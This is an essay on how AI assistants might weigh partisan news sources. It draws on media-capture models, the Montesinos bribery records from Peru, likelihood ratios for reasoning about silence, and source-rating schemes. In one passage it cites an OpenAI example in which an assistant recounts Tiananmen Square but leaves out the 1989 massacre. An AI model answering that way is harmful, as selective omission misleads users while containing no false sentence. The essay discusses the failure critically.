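# How AI assistants should weigh sources when every available outlet is partisan

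## What it means to have no neutral outlet

A partisan outlet is one whose choice or wording of news regularly serves a party, an owner, a movement or a government. Readers who doubt such an outlet normally turn to a neutral source, one with no stake in the dispute. In some countries and on some subjects, no news outlet is neutral. People still ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about these countries and subjects, and the assistants have to answer from sources that all have a side.

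In an invented case, police and demonstrators clash in the main square of a capital, and by evening several demonstrators and one police officer are dead. Four outlets cover the clash. State Television and the State News Agency report that gunmen in the crowd opened fire and that the police shot back. Opposition TV and a news site owned by the largest opposition party report that the police fired on peaceful marchers. No foreign reporter was in the square. A user asks an assistant whether the police fired first.

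The usual advice on weighing sources comes from media-literacy teaching. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, tells students to stop before believing or sharing, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims back to their original context. Teachers and librarians still recommend it. USMA Library's *What are some methods I can use to evaluate sources?*, a guide from the US Military Academy last updated in December 2025, pairs SIFT with "lateral reading", which means leaving a site to see what more trusted sources say about it. AI companies also assume that reliable sources are available. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to answer factual questions by relying on evidence-based information "from reliable sources".

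Most of this advice fails for the shooting in the square. Investigating the sources quickly turns up four agendas. Caulfield notes that an agenda does not make a source wrong (his example is a dairy industry video on the benefits of milk) and that a reader should interpret the source with the agenda in mind, but he does not explain how to do so when every source has one. There is no better coverage to find. Looking for agreement produces two outlets against two, and even that count is misleading. The two state outlets follow the line of one government, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent sources. If the government opened a third channel, the count would become three to two without adding any evidence about who shot first.

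An assistant can still try to trace a video clip back to the person who filmed it, whichever outlet aired it. Caulfield has since rebuilt the method for use with AI, and the version dated to March 2026 in Caulfield's *projects* seems to keep tracing, since its three steps are "get it in, track it down, follow up".

### Two real cases

Georgia came close to the invented case in the autumn of 2024. The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), an international body that observes elections, monitored six Georgian television stations for five weeks before the parliamentary vote and found bias on all of them (*Georgia Parliamentary Elections 26 October 2024*, 2024). On Formula, which the public associates with the opposition, 89% of the coverage of the ruling party's campaign was negative, and 88% of the coverage of one opposition coalition was positive. On pro-government Imedi,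 80% of the ruling party's coverage was positive, and 89% of the coverage of an opposition party, For Georgia, was negative. The public broadcaster would have seemed balanced to a reader who judged it by wording alone, because its tone was positive or neutral 89% of the time for all parties, but it gave 61% of its campaign coverage to the ruling party.

Besides television, there were smaller outlets, mostly online. ODIHR adds that people generally considered these more independent, and that they relied on international grants, which a new law on foreign influence put at risk.

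Yemen is a harder case. Two rival administrations have divided the country since 2014–2015, and State Media Monitor's *Yemen*, a 2026 survey of state media there, lists seven outlets, all under the editorial control of one side or the other. The Houthi movement in Sana'a and the internationally recognised government each have their own Yemen TV and SABA news agency, which publish competing accounts of the same events. If an assistant cites only "SABA", its user can't tell whose account it is giving. But *Funding Journalism in Yemen* (2024), which also counts private outlets, finds that 18 of 60 radio stations, 32 of 132 newspapers and magazines, 31 of 118 news websites and 3 of 26 satellite channels were free of the warring parties' control.

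Having "no neutral outlet" is usually a matter of degree, and an assistant should search before concluding that none exists. A station that is independent of the warring parties may still not be neutral, since it may favour a region or a donor. It is hard to say how many countries have no neutral outlet. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Reporters without borders* reports that the 2026 World Press Freedom Index places 52.2% of countries in the categories "difficult" or "very serious", the first time in the index's 25 years that more than half have fallen there. The index measures press freedom, however, and a government can harass journalists without having silenced or bought every one of them.

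### False, selected, unsaid

An outlet can mislead by stating falsehoods, by choosing among true facts, or by keeping silent. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares the opening paragraphs of three news reports on a battle between American troops and Iraqi fighters in Samarra in late 2003. Fox News reported that US forces killed "at least 54 Iraqis" and captured eight while fending off ambushes. The *New York Times* reported "as many as 54" insurgents dead, a toll that Iraqis disputed, and growing anger at America. Al Jazeera reported that commanders admitted having no proof of their count, and that the only corpses at Samarra's hospital were civilians, including a child. The three paragraphs give very different impressions, yet all of them could be true. We could conclude that one outlet had reported a falsehood only if Fox had denied that there were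 civilian corpses, or Al Jazeera had stated that no insurgents died.

Gentzkow and colleagues model this with two possible states of the world, L (good for the left) and R (good for the right). An outlet gathers facts *s* and publishes a report *n*, and its reporting strategy is the rule that determines *n* from *s*. They call it distortion when the rule produces false reports, and filtering when it passes on only some of the facts or a coarse summary of them. A truthful outlet is always at least as informative as one that distorts, but two outlets that filter usually can't be ranked this way, because each may be better for some purpose. For example, someone deciding whether to join tomorrow's march might be best served by an outlet that reports every police shooting and little else.

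Slant, a regular tendency to favour one side in selection, emphasis or wording, is different from inaccuracy. Researchers call slant informational bias when it comes from the choice of which true facts to include. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* that this bias is hard to catch because an account can be skewed without containing a false sentence. A fact-checker who went through Opposition TV's story line by line might find no errors and still need a second account to learn that an officer had died.

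In the model, hiding a fact counts as distortion, as when outlets can suppress a scandal but cannot invent one. It helps to treat silence separately here, because it leaves no text to check. Silence can still be evidence for a reader who knows the outlet's habits. State Television would readily show a gun that police had taken from a demonstrator. If it shows none for a week, that is some reason to think the police found none.

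Assistants can fail in these ways too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One answer that OpenAI marks as a violation describes the founding of the People's Republic, the parades and the monuments, but leaves out the 1989 massacre.

### Why "center" does not mean neutral

An outlet rated as centrist is not necessarily neutral, according to two of the organisations that publish charts placing American outlets on a line from left to right. AllSides, among the best known, has rated some 2,400 sources. According to its *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019), a center rating means only that an outlet does not predictably tilt left or right. Such an outlet may lean both ways at different times, may omit important perspectives, and may not be credible. AllSides does not rate accuracy, because it says doing so would require it to become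 a "Ministry of Truth", and it endorses only outlets that have passed a separate audit. Ad Fontes Media, a rival rater, says in *What the Poynter Critique Misses about the Media Bias Chart* that outlets in the middle of its own chart "do have biases", just less specifically left or right ones.

The middle also depends on who does the rating. According to AllSides' *Media Bias*, the ratings reflect "the average view of Americans". A public that had watched mostly state television for ten years would presumably place the center somewhere else.

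Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that "centrist" filtering has no special status. In their model, bias is a relation between two outlets. One outlet is to the right of another if a reader who expected the second outlet's reporting rule, but received the first's reports, would drift to the right. A scale built on that definition generally has no zero point. The middle also fails to answer the question about the square. Halfway between "the police fired first" and "the crowd fired first" is something like "shots were exchanged", which both sides could accept but which doesn't tell the user who fired first.

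### How an assistant comes to its answer

The language model behind an assistant draws on two bodies of text. The first is its training corpus, a very large collection of writing on which developers train the model to predict the next word. The model retains much of what that writing contained, including what people wrote about particular governments and news agencies. If the protest happened after developers collected the corpus, the model learned nothing about the protest from it, but may have picked up a view of the outlets.

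The second is whatever the assistant looks up. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, note that models relying on trained-in knowledge alone often make things up, and that developers therefore commonly add a search step. The name for this set-up is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For the user's question it would run roughly like this:

1. The assistant turns the question into a search query.
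2. A search system compares the query with a retrieval corpus, which may be the open web or a fixed collection, and returns the few passages that match best.
3. The assistant places those passages in the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes one answer from the passages and from what it learned in training.

Slant can get in at each step. The searches "did police fire on protesters" and "did rioters attack police" will fetch different pages. An outlet that publishes more, or in English, has more chances to match. In the last step, the model has to fit several articles into a paragraph, and the user does not see what it drops. Lai and colleagues stress that readers get one fluent text instead of the competing accounts behind it. Unlike a model without search, a model that retrieves passages also has to deal with contradictions between them. Schuster and colleagues list ambiguous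 names among the causes, along with outdated and false documents. Yemen's two SABAs would be an example of an ambiguous name.

### How much one report should count

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much a report from a partisan outlet should change a reader's belief in a claim. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose Opposition TV would report that the police fired first with probability 0.9 if they did and 0.6 if they did not (the numbers are made up). The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A reader who began at even odds, 1 to 1, multiplies by the ratio and gets odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

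Now add State Television, which blames the crowd. Say it would do so with probability 0.90 if the police fired first and 0.99 if they did not. That ratio is about 0.91, the odds fall to 1.36 to 1, and the reader ends at 58%. Two confident and opposite reports have moved the estimate by eight points between them, because each outlet would probably have published its story anyway. (Multiplying like this assumes that neither report influenced the other. If the opposition news site merely copied Opposition TV, its story has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing.)

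The arithmetic is easy, but estimating the 0.9 and the 0.6 is hard. In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, too, what a report means to a reader depends on the strategy the reader believes the outlet follows. If Opposition TV always adds 10,000 to the size of a crowd, a viewer who knows this can subtract 10,000 and recover the true figure, while one who doesn't will get the size wrong. To learn an outlet's habits, a reader needs some events where the truth became known from another source.

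### Four views of what the assistant should do

On the ranking view, the assistant should score outlets by reliability and rely most on the best of them, even if they are partisan. On the every-side view, it should report what each side says without giving a verdict. On the interests view, it should judge each report by what the outlet stood to gain from publishing it, which is an informal way of applying the likelihood ratio. On the records view, it should set the outlets aside where it can and check the claim against records such as footage, hospital lists and court files.

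Companies' published rules contain parts of the first two. OpenAI asks for a fair description of significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", with attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude for "professional reticence" about its own opinions on hot-button political issues, such as abortion. But who fired first is a question of fact, and declining to judge it extends reticence well beyond the case Anthropic had in mind.

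The disagreement between the four views depends partly on facts about the press and partly on facts about models. Ranking needs a measure of reliability, and it is not obvious how to get one without a neutral reference to score outlets against. Reporting every side requires that every side appear in the text a model learns from and searches. Media capture, the control of outlets through ownership, money, favours or threats, may prevent this. The interests view and the records view both require a model to weigh evidence, but in practice it may be responding to an outlet's name or to how often a claim appears. Anyone who hopes to get a fair answer by giving the assistant all four outlets at once is assuming that opposed slants cancel when a model mixes them. Lai and colleagues built a benchmark, PoliFrameQA, to test this.

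## How owners and governments gain control of the news

Governments can control the news without censoring it. Russia's 1993 constitution guarantees the freedom of the mass media and prohibits censorship. But by the early 2000s, state-controlled companies owned every national broadcaster, and a few wealthy people vulnerable to political pressure owned most national newspapers. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) gives this example before presenting what has become the standard economic model of media capture. The model describes what it costs a government to keep outlets silent, which helps a reader judge when all the outlets in a country are likely to leave out the same story.

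### What silence costs

The model has a politician in office, some outlets, and voters. Events run in this order:

1. The politician is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which. If she is bad, there is some chance that the outlets obtain proof of it. Either they all get the proof or none does. If she is good, there is nothing to find.
2. The government knows what the outlets have, and privately offers each of them money to keep quiet.
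3. Each outlet either takes the money and publishes nothing, or refuses and publishes the proof. Outlets that publish divide the extra audience, and the income from it, equally.
4. Voters see what has appeared and either keep the politician or replace her.

In this model, outlets can suppress proof but can't make it up, and one outlet that publishes it can inform every voter. The government therefore gains nothing by silencing only some outlets.

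Suppose that a scoop is worth 10 million to an outlet that publishes it alone, and that staying in power is worth 45 million to the government. If there are four outlets, the government has to offer each one 10 million to suppress the story, even though each would earn only 2.5 million if all four published. The government would not pay anyone unless it expected to silence everyone, so an outlet that receives an offer can assume that the other three will accept and that it would earn 10 million by publishing alone. Silencing all four costs 40 million, which is less than 45 million, so the government pays and nobody publishes the story. Silencing five would cost 50 million, so the government pays nobody and all five publish.

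In general, the government buys silence if *n* × *τ* × *a* is no more than *r*. Here *n* is the number of outlets, *a* is what the scoop is worth to an outlet that publishes it alone, *r* is the government's stake, and *τ* is a transaction cost, the amount the government must spend to get one unit of benefit to an outlet. In the example, *τ* was 1. If anti-bribery laws and the risk of prosecution raised it to 2, each outlet would cost 20 million, and the government could silence two outlets but not three.

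Besley and Prat define an outlet's independence by the transaction cost. They expect this cost to be lowest for state-owned outlets, unless their governance protects them as the BBC's does, and highest for private outlets with many shareholders. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and a government could help the group's car business by restricting car imports from Asia or investing in roads. Governments can also reward outlets with exclusive interviews, although each one is worth less when every outlet gets one.

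Even in this model, having more outlets does not always protect the press, because bribes can attract new ones. Suppose an outlet costs 2 million to run and there is an even chance of finding a scandal. In a free market, two outlets could expect 2.5 million each, while three would expect about 1.7 million each and lose money, so two would operate. But if the government is willing to pay off as many as four outlets at 10 million each, each of the four expects 5 million, which covers its costs. The captured market ends up with four outlets instead of two, and none of them reports the scandal.

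The cross-country evidence fits the model but is weak. Besley and Prat divided 88 countries by whether the state held more than 30% of the market among the top five newspapers. In countries above that threshold, the country's chief executive had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years in the rest, and corruption was also higher. They call this evidence crude and say it can't be read causally. Long-serving rulers have also had more time to acquire newspapers.

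### When competition makes capture cheaper

In *The Price of Silence*, Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) change two assumptions in Besley and Prat's model and find that more competition can make capture easier. First, they assume that only some voters look for political news. The others learn about a scandal only if the outlet they already follow reports it, so one small outlet can no longer inform the whole country. Second, they let profit rise faster or slower than readership, instead of in proportion to it.

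When there are many outlets, each reaches few people, so a politician can tolerate leaving some of them free. The others then cost less to bribe, because they would have to share the story with the free outlets and so give up less by staying quiet.

With more outlets, the politician still has to bribe more of them, so the total cost depends on whether the number of bribes rises faster than the size of each bribe falls. A simplified calculation (not theirs) shows how. Assume that he must silence 80% of outlets and that a scoop is again worth 10 million to a sole publisher. With five outlets, he bribes four and leaves one free, so an outlet that refused would get half of the interested readers. If profit is proportional to readership, that is worth 5 million, and the four bribes cost 20 million. With 50 outlets, he bribes 40 and leaves ten free. An outlet that refused would get one eleventh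 of the readers, worth about 0.9 million, so the 40 bribes cost about 36 million and competition still protects the press. But if profit is proportional to the square of readership, the bribes cost a total of 10 million with five outlets and only about 3.3 million with 50.

Trombetta and Rossignoli prove that, under that second kind of profit, the cost of capture falls to zero as the number of outlets grows. In some cases, the politician captures the press when there are few outlets, fails when there are more, and succeeds again when there are very many.

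How realistic this is depends mostly on whether competition leaves outlets poor enough to sell. Trombetta and Rossignoli offer some evidence that it does. They cite estimates by the economist Julia Cagé that a new newspaper cuts the circulation of existing ones by nearly 20% and their revenue by about 40%. They also quote a 2015 report by IREX, a non-profit organisation, on Bulgaria, where most traditional media ran at a loss and public institutions were the biggest advertisers, so the media supported any government, whatever its party. They call this evidence anecdotal. Still, it is enough reason to doubt that a long list of outlets proves the press is free, especially if most of them lose money.

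### Two sides competing for the same press

Both models have a single buyer, but in the invented case of the shooting in the square, a government and an opposition party each control outlets. Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025), in *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion*, find that opposing efforts like these don't balance each other.

In one model, two parties with opposite aims, called left and right, secretly spend money to capture individual news items, such as articles, talk shows or posts. If neither party succeeds, the journalist reports honestly on what happened. If one does, it can publish anything, including a fabrication. Readers can't see who was behind an item, but they know roughly how often each party succeeds and discount what they read accordingly.

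Likelihood ratios show how large the discount is. Suppose an honest journalist would publish a damning report with probability 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. The ratio is 10, which makes the report strong evidence. Now add a 25% chance that the right has captured the item, in which case it publishes the report whether or not the claim is true. The probability of publication becomes 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.40 if the claim is true and 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.265 if it is false. The ratio drops from 10 to about 1.5.

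The right would then do better to sometimes publish a milder report. A moderately unfavourable report with an honest ratio of 2 would persuade readers more than the damning one, until the right used it so often that readers discounted it too. In equilibrium, the party spreads its captured items over a range of favourable messages so that all of them persuade equally well. Past a certain point, a more extreme report moves a well-informed reader no further than a less extreme one.

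When opposing interests gain control of the news, published coverage becomes more extreme at both ends and readers learn less from it. An honest journalist with a damning story also suffers, because readers can't tell it from a planted one.

Competition between the left and the right to influence the news does not necessarily make each outlet balanced. If readers expect the left to capture a channel, they already discount its left-leaning stories, so those stories do the right less harm and give it less reason to spend money there. An earlier version of *Competitive Media Capture* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2022) shows that two identical outlets with identical audiences can end up captured by opposing lobbies. Yemen's rival pairs of state outlets and Georgia's opposed television stations look like this, although readers' demand for slant can also divide a market.

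For an assistant, the most useful part of this model may be that capture affects individual news items, and only some of them. Alonso and Padró i Miquel cite research by Budak, Goel and Rao on American news from 2013. About 20% of the *New York Times* articles they measured leaned left and 10% leaned right. At Fox News, about 25% leaned right and 14% left, and most political reporting at both outlets was neutral. Alonso and Padró i Miquel infer that the chance that a given item was captured was at most about 25% at either outlet. That estimate comes from two commercial American outlets and shouldn't be applied to a state broadcaster whose editors take instructions every day.

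### What the Peruvian government paid

Media capture usually leaves no records, but in Peru it did. Vladimiro Montesinos ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed judges, politicians and media owners. He demanded receipts, had people sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings, which gave him evidence he could use against anyone who turned on him. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records, along with testimony and press investigations, to list what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was Fujimori's re-election to a third term.

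| Whom Montesinos paid | Approximate monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Television channels, in total | more than $3 million |
| of which Channel 4, the most watched | $1.5 million |
| of which Channel 2 | $500,000 |
| Politicians, enough for a majority in Congress | less than $300,000 |
| Judges | $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) |

Montesinos paid $500,000 for the right to review Channel 2's news programmes each day before they aired, and the channel could not broadcast anything about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval. Under the contract, he owed a penalty of 1% a day if he paid late. He also paid the tabloid *El Tío* by the item. A headline on the front page cost him between $3,000 and $4,000, an inside article that filled a page cost $5,000, and shorter pieces cost $500. The government also became the country's largest advertiser.

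McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government's power. Besley and Prat's model may explain why television channels were paid more than politicians. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so he could replace one expensive member with another. He could not replace a large television channel, because any one of them could have broadcast the story on its own. Bargaining also affected the size of the bribes. One congresswoman got $50,000 a month when most politicians got between $5,000 and $20,000, apparently because she negotiated hard and her husband, a mayor, was part of the deal.

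Peru fits the later model better on one point, because Montesinos did not buy every outlet. He paid five private broadcasters and a cable service, and he already controlled the state channel, but he left alone Channel N, a cable channel that most Peruvians could not afford and that had only tens of thousands of viewers. Leaving it alone would have been a serious mistake if one free outlet were enough to inform every voter, as Besley and Prat assume. He seems to have judged that a channel with so few viewers couldn't affect the election.

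Fujimori won the May 2000 election, which was widely regarded as rigged. Three and a half months later, a tape of Montesinos paying an opposition congressman to switch sides appeared on television, and the government fell. Someone who had judged the government by Peru's main channels during the campaign would have had little warning.

### Advertising and official briefings

Most governments that influence the press use less crude methods. Trombetta and Rossignoli report that Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) found that Argentine newspapers tended to give less space to scandals when the government bought more advertising in them. The advertising may have bought silence, but the government might also have preferred to advertise in newspapers that were already friendly. For Hungary, Trombetta and Rossignoli cite a 2017 study by Szeidl and Szucs, which traces media capture to the misallocation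 of advertising. The exchange of favours there needs no secret contract, since buying advertisements is legal and a government can say it is reaching the public.

Ownership gives more direct control of the news. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi owned the largest private television group and, as prime minister, also had influence over the public broadcaster. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott, in *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*, cite a 2012 study by Durante and Knight as evidence that the government influenced the media while Berlusconi was in power.

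Their own study examines whether a government can distort the news in a country with strong legal protections and many competing, privately owned newspapers. They counted articles about human rights abuses by foreign governments in five large American newspapers between 1946 and 2010. They measured how closely each country was allied with the United States by how often it sided with Washington against Moscow in United Nations General Assembly votes. Then they looked at whether coverage of a country changed when it took a rotating seat on the UN Security Council, where an ally's vote is more valuable and its reputation presumably matters more to the American government.

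Between 1981 and 1992, under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, coverage of abuses rose when an unallied country joined the council and fell when a close ally did. Membership reduced the number of articles by an additional 53% for a country one standard deviation more allied than another. The effect was not significant under the presidents before or after them.

To check whether allies had behaved better while they were on the council, Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott compared the newspapers with other sources. The State Department's annual human rights reports followed the same pattern as the newspapers, but Amnesty International's reports did not. The researchers also draw on declassified memos about the Office of Public Diplomacy, a State Department unit under Reagan that gave cooperative journalists personal briefings, attacked the reputations of uncooperative ones, and placed opinion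 articles under false names.

A newer study, *Capturing the Fourth Estate* (Lai 2025), finds a similar bias but with different timing. Lai counted how often the same five newspapers mentioned 1,603 foreign leaders between 1960 and 2015. When leaders whose countries voted differently from the United States violated human rights, the newspapers mentioned them more, but there was no significant increase for aligned leaders. The pattern was stronger after the Cold War than during it, and did not depend on which party held the White House.

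The two studies measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott counted articles about abuses and tracked changes around a council seat, while Lai's main measure counts all mentions of a leader. Lai makes no causal claim. I put more trust in the general finding that coverage favours allies than in either account of its timing.

Lai's evidence on where the bias came from matters more for weighing sources. Between 2001 and 2015, White House and State Department briefings and press releases had the same bias as the newspapers, and the newspapers' bias was no longer statistically significant once Lai accounted for how often officials mentioned a leader. The bias appeared only for leaders of distant countries, where newspapers have fewer reporters. Americans' Google searches did not show this bias, which counts against the idea that newspapers were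 giving readers what they wanted. The *New York Times*, which has the most foreign correspondents of the five newspapers, showed no such bias in its total coverage but did in its negative coverage.

If this is right, a government can affect what newspapers cover by choosing what to talk about, without paying or threatening anyone. Five newspapers with different owners and politics may then all neglect the same story because they rely on the same briefings. They are dependent sources on that story, so their shared silence is much weaker evidence than five separate decisions not to cover it would be.

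### What silence is evidence of

Suppose a user asks the assistant whether the interior minister ordered the police to shoot in the square. The assistant searches and finds no report of an order. How much this should count against the claim depends on how likely the outlets would have been to report the order if the minister had given it.

Suppose the user starts at even odds that there was an order, and that reporters would find proof of it with probability 0.8 if there was one. If there was no order, there is nothing to find. A free press would therefore be silent with probability 0.2 if there was an order and 1 if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so silence lowers the odds to 1 to 5 and the probability of an order from 50% to 17%. A fully captured press would be silent either way, so the ratio is 1 and the user should stay at 50%.

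Usually the user won't know whether someone has silenced the press. The probability of silence given an order is then an average of the probabilities for a captured press and a free one, weighted by the chance of each. If the chance of capture is 90%, for example, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

| Chance that the whole press is captured | Probability of silence if there was an order | Probability of an order, after silence |
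|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 48% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

If the chance of capture is 90%, silence from every outlet in the country moves the estimate by only two percentage points. Adding more captured outlets would not change this.

The same reasoning holds in Besley and Prat's model. Voters who see no bad news rightly think better of the politician if the press is free, but keep the opinion they started with if the government has bought the press. Besley and Prat also conclude that countries without scandals have either extremely independent media or extremely pliable ones. If politicians can choose how much to steal, a very independent press deters them and so has little to report, while a very pliable press reports little whatever they do.

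The weight of an outlet's silence depends on what the outlet would want to report. State Television would hide an order to shoot, so its silence is almost no evidence about whether there was one. Opposition TV would want to report an order. If it would do so with probability 0.6 when there was one, and never when there wasn't, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the probability of an order from 50% to 29%. But Opposition TV may be willing to make the accusation without proof, which Besley and Prat's model rules out. If it would do that 30% of the time when there was no order, the probability of silence in that case is 0.7 instead of 1. The ratio becomes 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, and the probability of an order falls only to 36%.

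Governments can also suppress some facts more easily than others. In one extension of Besley and Prat's model, outlets choose how much to invest in reporting. Many outlets get the easy stories, but only the few with the best reporters get the hard ones. The government pays only the outlets that have the story, so it can afford to suppress the hard ones. In a country with ten outlets, the government from the first example could pay four of them. If only three had reporters good enough to obtain a written order from the ministry, it could suppress the order for 30 million, but it could not suppress a shooting that reporters from all ten had watched. An assistant that finds no report of the shooting has fairly good reason to doubt that it happened, but finding no report of the order is much weaker evidence that the minister never gave one.

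## The view that outlets should be ranked by reliability

Two partisan outlets can favor the same story but differ in how readily they would publish it if it were false. Suppose Opposition TV accuses the police only when it has footage or two named witnesses, so it reports that the police fired first with probability 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they did not. The opposition news site prints whatever the party sends it, and its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 4 for the television report and 1.5 for the website's, so a reader who began at even odds would reach 80% after seeing only the television report but 60% after seeing only the website's. Opposition TV therefore deserves much more attention than the website, even though both serve the opposition.

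On the ranking view, an assistant should score outlets for reliability in advance and rely on those with the best scores, whichever side they serve. This takes less work than checking each claim separately, because one score can be used for millions of questions. It also takes into account an outlet's record, which a single story doesn't show. If an outlet has often had to retract its accusations, that is a reason to doubt the next one, even when nobody can check it yet.

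The view assumes that an outlet's record on past stories carries over to the story in question. Suppose four fifths of State Television's stories don't involve the government, and it is right 95% of the time on those and 50% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 86%. An assistant that applied this figure to a story about the police would multiply the odds that the story is true by 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6, when it should leave them unchanged.

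### How three raters grade outlets

NewsGuard, a New York company, scores news sites from 0 to 100 by adding up points for nine criteria. A site gets 22 points if it does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content, and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. It gets 12.5 points each for correcting errors and separating news from opinion, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The remaining 25 points are for disclosure, such as naming the owner and labelling advertisements. Advertisers use the scores to decide where to place their ads, according to FIRE, a free-speech organisation that represents NewsGuard in court.

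None of these criteria requires neutrality, so a party newspaper could score 100. A rater can check many of them, such as whether a site publishes corrections, without knowing who is right about any disputed event. The most heavily weighted criterion, however, requires the rater to decide what is false. An outlet that failed only that criterion would still score 78, and a state broadcaster could collect most of the disclosure points by naming the government as its owner.

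Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list, *Perennial sources*, of outlets they have repeatedly debated. They sort these into "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", with a blacklist for sites that post spam. An editor closes each debate by weighing the arguments instead of counting votes. Under Wikipedia's rules, a reliable source need not be neutral, which is also the central claim of the ranking view. The editors also grade some outlets by subject. They accept China's Xinhua news agency for much routine reporting, but not on subjects where the Chinese government has a reason to use it for propaganda. Grading by subject deals with the problem of State Television's 86%, as long as somebody can identify the subjects prone to propaganda in advance.

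The State Media Monitor grades outlets on control instead of accuracy. Its survey of Yemen found that one side or the other controlled each of the seven state outlets. Dragomir (2022), in *A Typology*, sorts state and public media into seven grades by funding, ownership and governance, and editorial autonomy. The grades run from State Controlled, through two for captured outlets and three for independent outlets that the state funds or manages, up to Independent Public. The Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) describes State Controlled outlets as fully subordinate to the authorities and working as propaganda arms.

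Researchers at the Media and Journalism Research Center look for laws or official statements that give an outlet a propaganda role. According to the center's *State Media Monitor Methodology*, they also use media articles, reports by NGOs and academics, and interviews with experts or people inside the outlet. This makes sense, but it means an outlet's grade can depend on what other outlets have reported about it.

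These grades often can't rank the outlets within a country. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (2025) puts 512 of 606 outlets, or 85%, in the controlled or captured grades and only 19 in the highest one. Knowing that Yemen's two SABA agencies both serve an administration doesn't help a reader choose between them.

Control over an outlet can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched the Monitor's grades to news websites, and its data place Al Jazeera in the lowest grade, along with the Kenya News Agency. Wikipedia's editors have rated Al Jazeera generally reliable, while warning that it is partisan on some subjects. Both judgements could be correct, but an assistant would treat the same Al Jazeera article very differently depending on which list its developer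 loaded as a "reliability score".

### Giving the grades to a model

The simplest way to use grades is to have the search system drop every passage from an outlet below some cut-off, so that it never reaches the model. In the square example, a filter that removed the two state outlets could also remove the fact that a police officer had died, if the opposition outlets left it out.

Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, developed a less drastic method called credibility-aware generation. The assistant retrieves passages as usual, but the model sees each one with a label of high, medium or low credibility. Ordinary models made little use of these labels, so the researchers trained models on examples whose answers follow the more credible passages and explain why. The trained models did better when many of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, outdated or false.

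Those tests had known right answers, and the labels mostly pointed towards them. If a developer labelled State Television "low" and Opposition TV "medium", the same training would lead the model to write that the police fired first and to mention State Television's version as a denial. That answer would be only as good as the labels. (Models also favour some sources over others without being given any labels, so a developer's grades would be competing with preferences from training.)

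### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

A rater that penalises falsehood has to decide what is false, and the outlets it marks down can accuse it of deciding for political reasons. A US government agency has made the same accusation.

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he said the company seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. He became FTC chairman in January 2025, and that May the agency ordered NewsGuard to hand over records about its ratings, methods, customers and finances going back to 2018.

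NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages. In January 2026 it petitioned the FTC to cancel the demand, and in February it sued. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) accuses the agency of policing private speech. Ferguson had said in 2024 that no government agency should do that.

Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* rejected the petition in March, including the part that relied on his own remarks. By his account, the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising. The demand to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding, and NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published. This antitrust argument doesn't depend on any of NewsGuard's ratings being wrong.

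The FTC has restricted NewsGuard's customers. When it approved the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, it barred the merged company from agreeing with third parties to steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. In September 2025, after comments from Newsmax, GB News and others, it expanded the definition of those viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on whether an outlet follows journalistic standards.

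The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) imposes similar terms on the advertising group WPP. For ten years, WPP's media-buying business may not use ratings of this kind to place advertisements in the United States unless an advertiser expressly asks for them. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. With a later order against Havas, the FTC has bound all six of the largest agencies.

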